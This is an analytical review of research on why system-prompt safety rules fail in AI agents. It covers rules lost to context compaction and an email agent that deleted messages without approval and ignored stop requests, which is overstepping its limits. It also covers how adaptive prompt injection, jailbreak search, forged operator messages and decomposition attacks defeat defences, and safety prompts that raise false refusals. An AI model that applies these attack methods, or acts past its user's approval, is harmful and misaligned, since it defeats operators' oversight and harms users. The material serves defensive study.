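To test whether deletion was the cause, Chen had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Across five models, including sessions with attacks on the summary, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. A majority vote of three other judges on a smaller sample gave almost the same result, though one of them was useless because it marked every rule as missing.

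Chen's experiment with GLM-5.1 gives more direct evidence. The model never broke the rules when it had an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke them 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so length can't explain the difference.

Chen also had three models act on each other's summaries. With GLM's summaries, all three broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time. GLM broke them 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so its good score in the main test came from how well it summarised. The acting model also made a difference. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules 33% of the time and DeepSeek 93%, so Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent is slightly too strong.

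The headline rate of 30% depends on a tight limit on the length of the summary. In Chen's tests, lowering the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23% and raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Larger models working on real programming tasks lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs. The user's first message set three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries were about six times as likely to lose instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were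 to lose descriptions of what to build.

But for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often hardly affected scores. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to recover the state of its work, while a rule given in the conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. A company that monitors only whether its agents finish their tasks would not notice that a rule had been lost.

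### Where the rule was stored

Chen placed the same company-specific rules in different parts of the context and then compacted the context. Violations rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user message, 45 when they were in the agent's memory and 33 when they were in a tool's output. Violations did not rise when the rules were in a system message that the software preserved.

That last result is almost true by definition, because the software did not summarise the system message, but it is very important in practice. This kind of deletion does not affect a safety prompt in a preserved system message, but it can remove rules that arrive later or by another route, such as a policy document the agent opens or an instruction the user gives in the morning and expects the agent to follow all day. Salle and colleagues' software also kept the system prompt, but not the user's first message.

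Developers should check what their software preserves when it compacts a session's history. Microsoft's Agent Framework keeps system messages during compaction. Chen tested other widely used components with the rule outside the system message. DeepSeek's violation rate was 65% with a summary built in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summariser, and 100% with an AutoGen component that drops the oldest messages.

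An incident in February 2026 seems to have followed the same pattern. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent running on her own computer to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. In a post that Willison reproduces, she wrote that "it lost my original instruction". The agent started deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

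The evidence for the cause is Yue's account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" but might have missed something. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says it attempted to delete emails. Compaction could explain why the agent acted without approval, but not why it ignored the messages Yue sent afterwards.

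### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, copies each rule into a protected store, puts it back word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. This eliminated violations in all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. It did not make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

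Pinning requires a rule that the software can identify and quote, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody has written down. It also only keeps the rule in the context, and the model must still apply it when it's relevant. In one test, adding a recent message that was falsely attributed to the operator and cancelled the rule raised violations from zero to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no message could override reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules outside the text the model reads, since anyone who can add to that text can imitate them. Attackers can also plant text that makes a summariser leave out a rule, though pinning withstood the fixed versions of this attack that Chen tried.

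An external check avoids the problem if it keeps its own copy of the constraint. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, tested agents that write code to control a robot arm. The prompt prohibited touching a particular obstacle, but the agent would restate the rule and then hit the obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra, adding software that checked planned movements against the obstacle's position, along with a procedure for approaching objects safely, raised the share of runs without a collision from 34.4% to 91.9%. The researchers attribute the failures more to poor planning than to forgetting, but a growing context can't weaken the check because the software stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation.

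### Agents that become safer as they work

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found the opposite effect. They gave seven open-weight models up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance or listing files, followed by one of 400 harmful requests involving fraud, privacy violations, unauthorised access or manipulating people. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent did anything harmful or intended to.

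The researchers ran the test with an ordinary system prompt and with one that also told the model to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests. The test is one of the few experiments to measure a safety prompt's effect at different points in a session. The table shows the share of safe outcomes when the harmful request came first and when it followed 20 ordinary tasks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, 0 → 20 tasks | Safety prompt, 0 → 20 tasks |
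|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% → 57.8% | 14.8% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% → 61.9% | 60.6% → 87.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1% → 72.5% | 68.9% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1% → 79.1% | 77.5% → 87.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1% → 67.4% | 78.6% → 78.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% → 75.0% | 71.8% → 82.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% → 91.8% | 89.6% → 94.8% |

Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start, and the safety prompt helped at both stages. With the prompt, a gap between the two stages remained, though it almost disappeared in Qwen3.5 9B. In six of the seven models, the prompt added fewer points after 20 tasks than at the start, but those models had also become safer without it and had less room to improve.

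Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. The safety prompt raised the share of safe outcomes by only 9 percentage points when the harmful request came first. When the request came after one ordinary task, the prompt raised the share by 42 points, from 38.8% to 80.4%. The prompt was in the context in both cases.

Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more cautious. They tested which parts of the history mattered by replacing them. Keeping the task requests but blanking the agent's replies improved safety by an average of 17 points over an empty history, while keeping only the replies improved it by 8. However, random text helped Qwen3.5 9B more than real tasks did, so the explanation doesn't fit every model.

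The researchers recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users reach it. This also improved safety on two other benchmarks, by an average of 23 and 8 points, and hardly changed the models' scores on ordinary tool use. The agents therefore probably hadn't begun refusing everything, but those scores don't show how they would treat harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The researchers did not test any leading commercial models.

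### Why sessions can have opposite effects

These results are compatible because the experiments tested different rules after different histories. Sun and colleagues used requests that safety training already teaches models to refuse, and their safety prompt asked for nothing more specific. Ordinary work may make a model more likely to apply that training, but it can't do the same for a ban on bullet points or outside email, which the model knows about only from the context. Chen's results fit this explanation, since losing the text of a rule did little harm when the model had already learned the norm.

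The histories also differ in content. A harmful request after 20 legitimate tasks stands out, and the agent hasn't already given in to part of it. Salmani and Lewis's models had a history full of demands for the same harmful thing, and often of their own partial compliance. Sun and colleagues also didn't compact the history, so their safety prompt stayed in the context throughout.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent keeps following a company-specific ban through a full day's work when the system prompt is preserved. Chen's sessions were a few thousand tokens long, and Gamage's reached about 35,000. Until someone runs that longer test, a developer should try both kinds of request early and late in a session. Over an hour, an agent could get better at refusing fraud and worse at following the company's email rule, and a test of only its first message would miss both changes.

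## Attackers who adapt to the prompt

An attacker can keep changing a request until the system prompt fails to stop it. This is a special case of distribution shift because the attacker, unlike a customer who writes to a booking assistant in Swahili, deliberately looks for inputs on which the safeguard fails. The safeguard's record on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

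Suppose there are 1,000 ways to ask the office assistant to email an outsider, and its rule holds for 990 of them. If ordinary users choose among them at random, the rule fails 1% of the time. An attacker who finds one of the other ten can reuse it and get past the rule every time.

### Average-case and worst-case tests

An average-case test measures how often a safeguard fails on a typical mix of inputs:

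average failure rate = Σ P(x)F(x),

where P(x) is the probability of input x, and F(x) is 1 if the safeguard fails on it and 0 if it holds. A worst-case test looks for the most successful attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's adversarial robustness as

1 − sup Risk(a, f), over all attacks a in a permitted set,

where f is the model and "sup" means the highest risk that any permitted attack can reach.

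Testers can't try every attack, so in practice they can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack they found. If a fixed set of attacks succeeds 1% of the time, the most successful attack could still work every time.

Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones against recent frontier models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that about 50,000 attempts to disguise requests with fixed methods succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An adaptive search succeeded 5.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5's rate was lower partly because it declined to answer more often.

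### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They chose an attack to suit each defence. Their automated attackers tried a text, observed how the defended system responded, and used the result to improve the next attempt. They also ran a contest for human attackers, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

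Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO uses an algorithm to find a safety prompt that blocks known jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that plants text in an agent's working material to divert the agent from its task. The table shows the success rate for one fixed attack and then for an adaptive search with up to 800 queries per task.

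| Model | No prompt defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise this as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95% for both defences. The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, which let through only 5% of the fixed attacks even without spotlighting. On the other models, the prompts reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks by at most 10 percentage points.

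The summary also leaves out GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. The researchers therefore go too far in saying that the prompts made the models no more robust. They expect that attackers with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but spotlighting would still have made them work harder. The six-point improvement from sandwiching is less convincing because results vary a lot between runs of the search.

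On the other three models, the prompts barely slowed the attacker. Successful attacks on Gemini took a median of 13 queries without a prompt defence and 14 with either one. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference in the types of attack that worked with and without the prompts. Sandwiching, for example, draws attention to the user's task, which does little against text that presents the attacker's task as part of the user's.

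RPO did no better. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time, and one that used the model's internal calculations 96%. RPO had optimised the prompt against a collection of earlier attacks, and the prompt's protection didn't extend to new ones. Nasr and colleagues write that real attacks "will inevitably be out of distribution".

Contest participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt a scenario that the search tried once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

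### Defences trained into the weights

The three trained defences failed as well. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, succeeded 100% of the time. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, and the attacker bypassed it in every case tested, often by imitating a system message.

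The developers of all three defences had trained models on attacks they prepared themselves. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training gave lasting protection only if an attacker kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that training on attacks remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies.

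Training slowed the attacker more than the prompts did. The median successful attack took 14 queries on Llama 3.3 and 37 on MetaSecAlign, while adding a prompt to Llama 3.3 raised the median to 17 at most. The difference would hardly matter to an attacker with a few hundred queries, but it might matter to one limited to 20.

External checks that used a model to detect attacks also failed often. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would certainly fail in most of their scenarios. The paper therefore isn't evidence that every defence fails, though the excluded systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

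### What prompts do against a weaker attacker

Most attackers don't have hundreds of attempts, so a prompt that eventually fails may still stop some of them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) gave a small attacking model ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The table compares its success with that of a fixed set of prompts tried once. The layered defence combines spotlighting and a safety reminder with an output check, in which the model reviews its own reply separately from the conversation.

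| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed → ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed → ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% → 60.3% | 8.0% → 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% → 56.7% | 7.0% → 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% → 45.0% | 4.0% → 11.7% |

Both prompt defences still helped when the attacker could try again. On Llama, the safety reminder stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Spotlighting was almost twice as easy to beat as the reminder against these attackers, but the fixed test showed no clear difference between the two. A developer who relied on the fixed test might have chosen the worse defence.

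Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can talk a model out of treating text as data more easily than out of a safety obligation. Another possible reason is that the reminder made Llama refuse more readily. With the reminder, refusals of safe requests in XSTest rose from 8.0% to 22.8%, and refusals of unsafe ones from 96.5% to 99.0%. By the signal detection formulas, the model became much more inclined to refuse (c fell from −0.2 to −0.8) but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (d′ was 3.2 without the reminder and 3.1 with it).

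The attacker gained mostly from having more attempts rather than from learning from the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to undefended Qwen, it succeeded on 72 when it could read the replies and on 70 when it could see only that an attempt had failed. Making refusals less informative would therefore have done little to stop this attacker, though a more capable one might make better use of the replies.

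The output check accounted for most of the layered defence's advantage over spotlighting. On Qwen, adding the reminder to spotlighting lowered attack success on the fixed set by only two percentage points, and adding the check then lowered it from 18.3% to 9.7%. Prompt defences all depend on the model following an instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the check examines the reply separately from that text.

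Safety prompts also help the latest models in ordinary testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how the models handled harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. This is evidence that the instructions help against everyday misuse, but it doesn't show how well they work against someone who keeps searching for an exception.

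### How a short test can mislead

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran much longer attacks. They put three secrets in a system prompt and let an automated attacker make ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and defender, with its safety filters turned off.

None of the prompt defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, or 250 attempts. But plain rules against revealing secrets failed in round 49, markers around the user's text in round 84, labels giving the system prompt top priority in round 247, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt in round 277. The order could partly reflect luck, since Deep and colleagues report only one long run for each of these defences. The attacker typically made almost no progress for many rounds and then succeeded suddenly, so a developer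 who stopped testing early would have had little warning.

An external filter that blocked replies containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, including runs that combined it with other defences. However, the test counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared in its original form, which is also what the filter looked for. An altered secret could therefore have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

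### What a query budget measures

A query budget is the number of times an attacker may try something on the defended system. *Fair ASR* (2026) measures the attack success rate at each budget B, counting a request as broken if any of the first B attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate would be

ASR(B) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ.

If p = 1%, an attacker would succeed about 10% of the time within ten attempts and 63% of the time within 100. The success rate in a single-attempt test would be 1%.

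Real attempts aren't independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 17.8% success rate for a single prompt injection attempt against an agent using a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th, but the reported rate was 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Evidently, some targets resist many attempts that would succeed against other targets. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked, so a result from one product may not apply to another that uses the same model.

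### Automated attackers in 2026

By autumn 2026, human-written attacks from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger automated attackers could still break these models.

They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's task and reads a tool result that an attacker can alter. The attacker tries to make the agent take one unrelated but harmless action, such as recording a health measurement while the user is booking a tutor. Safety training gives the model no reason to refuse such an action, so the model has to recognise that instructions in a tool's output have no authority.

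Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked in eight teams, sharing notes and their best results. Each copy could make 20 queries per scenario, for a total of 320. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they found no successful attack.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
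| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is a large improvement on the models that Nasr and colleagues tested, and it appeared unbreakable when a weaker model attacked it. But the strongest attacker broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries and another 21 with the rest of its budget. The attacker's success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, so the 66% of scenarios it didn't break may not be permanently safe.

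Attackers can also reuse what they learned in earlier scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios at 150 queries when the attacker started with no stored strategies. This fell to 5% when the attacker could save strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios.

The test gave attackers advantages that many real attackers lack. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model, and the attackers could practise on the exact scenario and get a score for each attempt. A real attacker who plants text on a web page may not know what the user will ask or which tools the agent has. The researchers also didn't vary the system prompt, so their results don't show how much a safety prompt would add.

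OpenAI has tried the kind of training that Nasr and colleagues thought was needed. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a group of defending models that learned alongside it, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in a separate exercise where it could revise its attempts. On attacks and tasks withheld from training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, and the researchers describe robustness as "far from solved". An attacker that had no part in the model's training would be a stricter test.

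### Why the attacker's cost still matters

A defence can be useful without being unbreakable if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth to the attacker. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from computer security. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, even though the second takes ten times as many attempts to break.

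The number of queries is only a rough measure of effort, because some attacks need far more computation per query than others. For Qwen2.5 7B, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that an attack using the model's internals needed more than 17 times as much computation to reach 50% success as one using ready-made templates.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than 75% of test requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Random combinations of known techniques produced one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they produced none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers excluded attacks that adapt to the target, so the last two models may still be vulnerable to them.

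Later successes can cost less than the first, because an attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak can spread the $278 over hundreds of requests or share the jailbreak with other people. Expertise also made the search more productive. Random search found 18 reusable jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while combinations chosen by experts produced 231 in 500.

For the office assistant, a prompt rule that takes 300 attempts to beat may be enough to protect the minutes of a routine meeting, especially if someone notices the failed attempts. It would be poor protection for a bid worth millions, because a competitor could easily make that many attempts. An attacker who can reach the goal without asking for anything forbidden doesn't need to make them.

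## What happens when a harmful task is split up

A careful enough reader could recognize a disguised request, because the attacker is still asking for something forbidden. In a decomposition attack, however, every request may be one that honest people also make, and the harm comes from what the attacker does with the combined answers.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives recruitment fraud as an example. People seeking remote jobs under false identities had language models help them with cover letters and interview questions. A system prompt could forbid helping with identity fraud, but an impostor's request for a cover letter looks like anyone else's. The model can't tell that the rule applies, because nothing in its context reveals the fraud.

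Real attackers have also split up harmful tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in attempts to infiltrate about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic said the attackers had broken the work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks". The case doesn't show how much this helped them get past Claude's safeguards.

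### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker who splits a task also has to combine the answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a weak model can do this. Many harmful tasks have a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker can give the hard part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy part to a weak model that doesn't.

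In one of their tests, models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused and succeeded in none of 300 cases. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% and failed the rest mostly because it wasn't capable enough. Together they succeeded in 43%. When Llama split the task but did all the parts itself, it succeeded in only 3%, so the gain came from Opus's help, not from splitting alone. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24% by itself and 50% with Opus.

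These models are obsolete, and GPT-4, not a security expert, judged the programs. The experiment still shows that the attack would have worked even if Opus had always obeyed a rule against writing insecure code.

### Agents that refuse the whole task but not its parts

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a benchmark called DecompBench to test decomposition attacks on agents. They catalogued 335 neutral actions available to an agent in a test environment with real workplace software, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then outlined 101 harmful tasks by hand, each as a set of abstract steps showing which steps depended on others. Software matched actions to the steps, one language model rejected implausible combinations, and another wrote the task descriptions. The researchers then checked every task.

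The resulting 253 tasks fall into eight categories, and almost half concern audit tampering or financial crime. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, for a total of 1,522.

Kothamasu and colleagues checked whether the subtasks looked harmless by running each one separately through three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks safe. Guard models can be unreliable on newly written text, but a person who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with the models' labels 95% to 99% of the time.

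The researchers gave each agent one subtask at a time and cleared the conversation history after each one, to simulate an attacker who uses a different account for every subtask. The agent could see earlier work only through the changes left in files, databases and other services. An attack succeeded only if the agent made every change that the harmful task required.

| Agent | Refused, whole task → split task | Attack success rate, whole task → split task |
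|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% → 14.6% | 0% → 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% → 16.6% | 0% → 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% → 9.1% | 0% → 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 6.2% | 0% → 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% → 5.5% | 2.8% → 53.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% → 5.7% | 0% → 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 23.8% → 1.8% | 15.7% → 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its parts. Tasks had six parts on average, so if a random 3% of parts looked harmful, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.97⁶). That is close to the highest refusal rate in the table. The agents may therefore have refused little except the occasional part that looked harmful by itself.

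Most of the split tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake, such as sending a database a malformed command. Refusals accounted for between 3% and 32% of the failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer attacks than the smaller models from the same companies, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. The larger models also refused more often, but that explains only part of the difference. Mistakes are unreliable protection, since the next model may not make them.

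Splitting a task also makes it easier to complete, so part of the rise in attack success doesn't come from weaker safeguards. Qwen3-Coder refused 24% of the tasks given whole. If it had attempted those too, and succeeded as often as it did on the rest, it would have completed about 21% of all tasks, but it completed 32% when the tasks were split. The fall in refusals is therefore better evidence of how splitting affects safeguards.

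All seven agents ran with their default safety settings, and the researchers did not vary the system prompt. The results therefore can't show how much of the protection on whole tasks came from a system prompt, or whether a different prompt would have helped on split tasks.

### Questions that a weak model can't answer alone

If an attacker's own model could do a task anyway, it matters little whether a stronger model helps. Brown and colleagues therefore measure misuse uplift:

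Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

To measure this, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models get wrong, safe models refuse, and strong models could answer if they didn't refuse. GPT-4.1 produced 4,800 candidates by rewriting questions from WMDP, a public test of potentially dangerous knowledge, to make them more harmful. Three strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. After removing the questions that weak models could answer, the researchers were left with 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions. They treated agreement between the strong models as a sign that an answer was correct, so a few answers could be wrong.

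In the main test, the attacker used Qwen2.5 7B and could call the strong model 12 times per question. The table shows the share of the biology questions answered correctly when the attacker asked the strong model directly, used the most successful of four jailbreak methods, or split each question up using the researchers' improved method.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split up |
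|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

The questions were multiple choice, and the weak model alone did about as well as random guessing. Its score is the baseline for uplift, rather than the scores in the first column, some of which fell below chance because of refusals.

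Splitting up the task beat jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 still answered only 48% of the smaller questions, so many of them must have looked suspicious. In a separate test, splitting up questions that GPT-4.1 would answer directly made the results worse. The attack therefore seems to work by avoiding refusals, not by giving the models more chances to reason.

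### Judging a user's requests together

Brown and colleagues also tested whether an external check could detect the attack. They compared the pieces of their harmful questions with pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which leading models answer without objection. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

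Llama Guard 3, judging one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

If the detector's scores follow two equal bell curves, AUC converts to discriminability by the formula

d′ = √2 × z(AUC).

An AUC of 0.60 gives a d′ of about 0.4, at which a safeguard would have to refuse about 36% of the harmless pieces to refuse half of the harmful ones. If a model can tell the pieces apart no better than this, a stricter safety prompt that only lowers its threshold for refusing will turn away many honest users.

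A stateful safeguard has more information because it also uses the user's earlier requests. The simplest kind checks only the most recent ones, but an attacker can push the suspicious requests out of view by sending many ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues' version gives every request a harmfulness score and keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the user's history. A model then reads these together and decides whether they suggest misuse. If they do, the provider blocks the user's further requests.

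This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at identifying what a group of them had in common.

At an AUC of 0.86 (a d′ of about 1.5), catching half of the harmful users would mean blocking about 6% of the harmless ones, far too many for a public service. Attackers could also mix in ordinary requests, and the provider would then have to lower its threshold to catch them, causing more false alarms. The method also requires the provider to link all of a person's requests, which an attacker can prevent by using several accounts.

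### Letting the agent see its earlier work

DecompBench cleared the history between subtasks, so its agents had little chance to notice a pattern. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested coding agents with and without the history. It uses 199 sets of three routine-looking programming tickets, and the tickets in each set together introduce a security flaw into a web application. The attacker can assign tickets, and the agent never learns what they are for. After the agent finished, a program tried to exploit the flaw.

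Nine agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases when a harmful change was split into tickets and they handled each ticket in a new session. They refused only twice across all the runs with split tickets. Four of the agents also received the full change as a single request, and then they produced exploitable code at most 20% of the time. When given the single request, the Claude models mostly refused, while the GPT models mostly wrote a safer version.

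Keeping the conversation history across all three tickets lowered the attack success rate by 23 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for GPT-5.4. In Steinberg and Gal's figures for these four agents, the reductions amount to only 4% to 35% of the gap between split and single requests, which doesn't support their statement that the history closed about half of it. So the agents often failed to recognize the harmful task even when they had access to all three tickets.

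One of the refusals suggests that a safety prompt was already in place. When Claude Opus 4.6 declined a single request, it wrote, "My instructions require me to avoid introducing security vulnerabilities". The model was running in Claude Code, whose system prompt may contain such a rule. If so, the rule was also present when the same model completed the tickets. However, a model's description of its instructions doesn't prove what they contain. In the same refusal, the model also objected that the request explicitly asked for a vulnerability, although Steinberg and Gal describe the single requests as ordinary technical descriptions. If some were more explicit than that, the comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting.

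### Warning the model about split tasks

A developer could use the system prompt to warn the model that harmless-looking requests may add up to something harmful. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning on agents. Each of its 483 cases is a series of tool calls in which only the last is harmful. The agent received a history in which the earlier calls had already been made, and an automated attacker then had three turns to persuade it to make the last one.

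The warning told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of every tool call for everyone affected. It also said that an action that seems harmless alone may become harmful when combined with earlier requests. The table shows the attack success rate after the attacker's first and third turns.

| Agent | No defence, first → third turn | Warning, first → third turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% → 93.4% | 58.6% → 86.7% |
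| Qwen3 32B | 85.3% → 93.2% | 71.0% → 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.7% → 91.3% | 70.6% → 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% → 94.0% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

By the third turn, the warning had lowered attack success by only 7 to 14 percentage points across the four agents. GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 30% on the first turn to 6% on the third as the attacker changed its approach.

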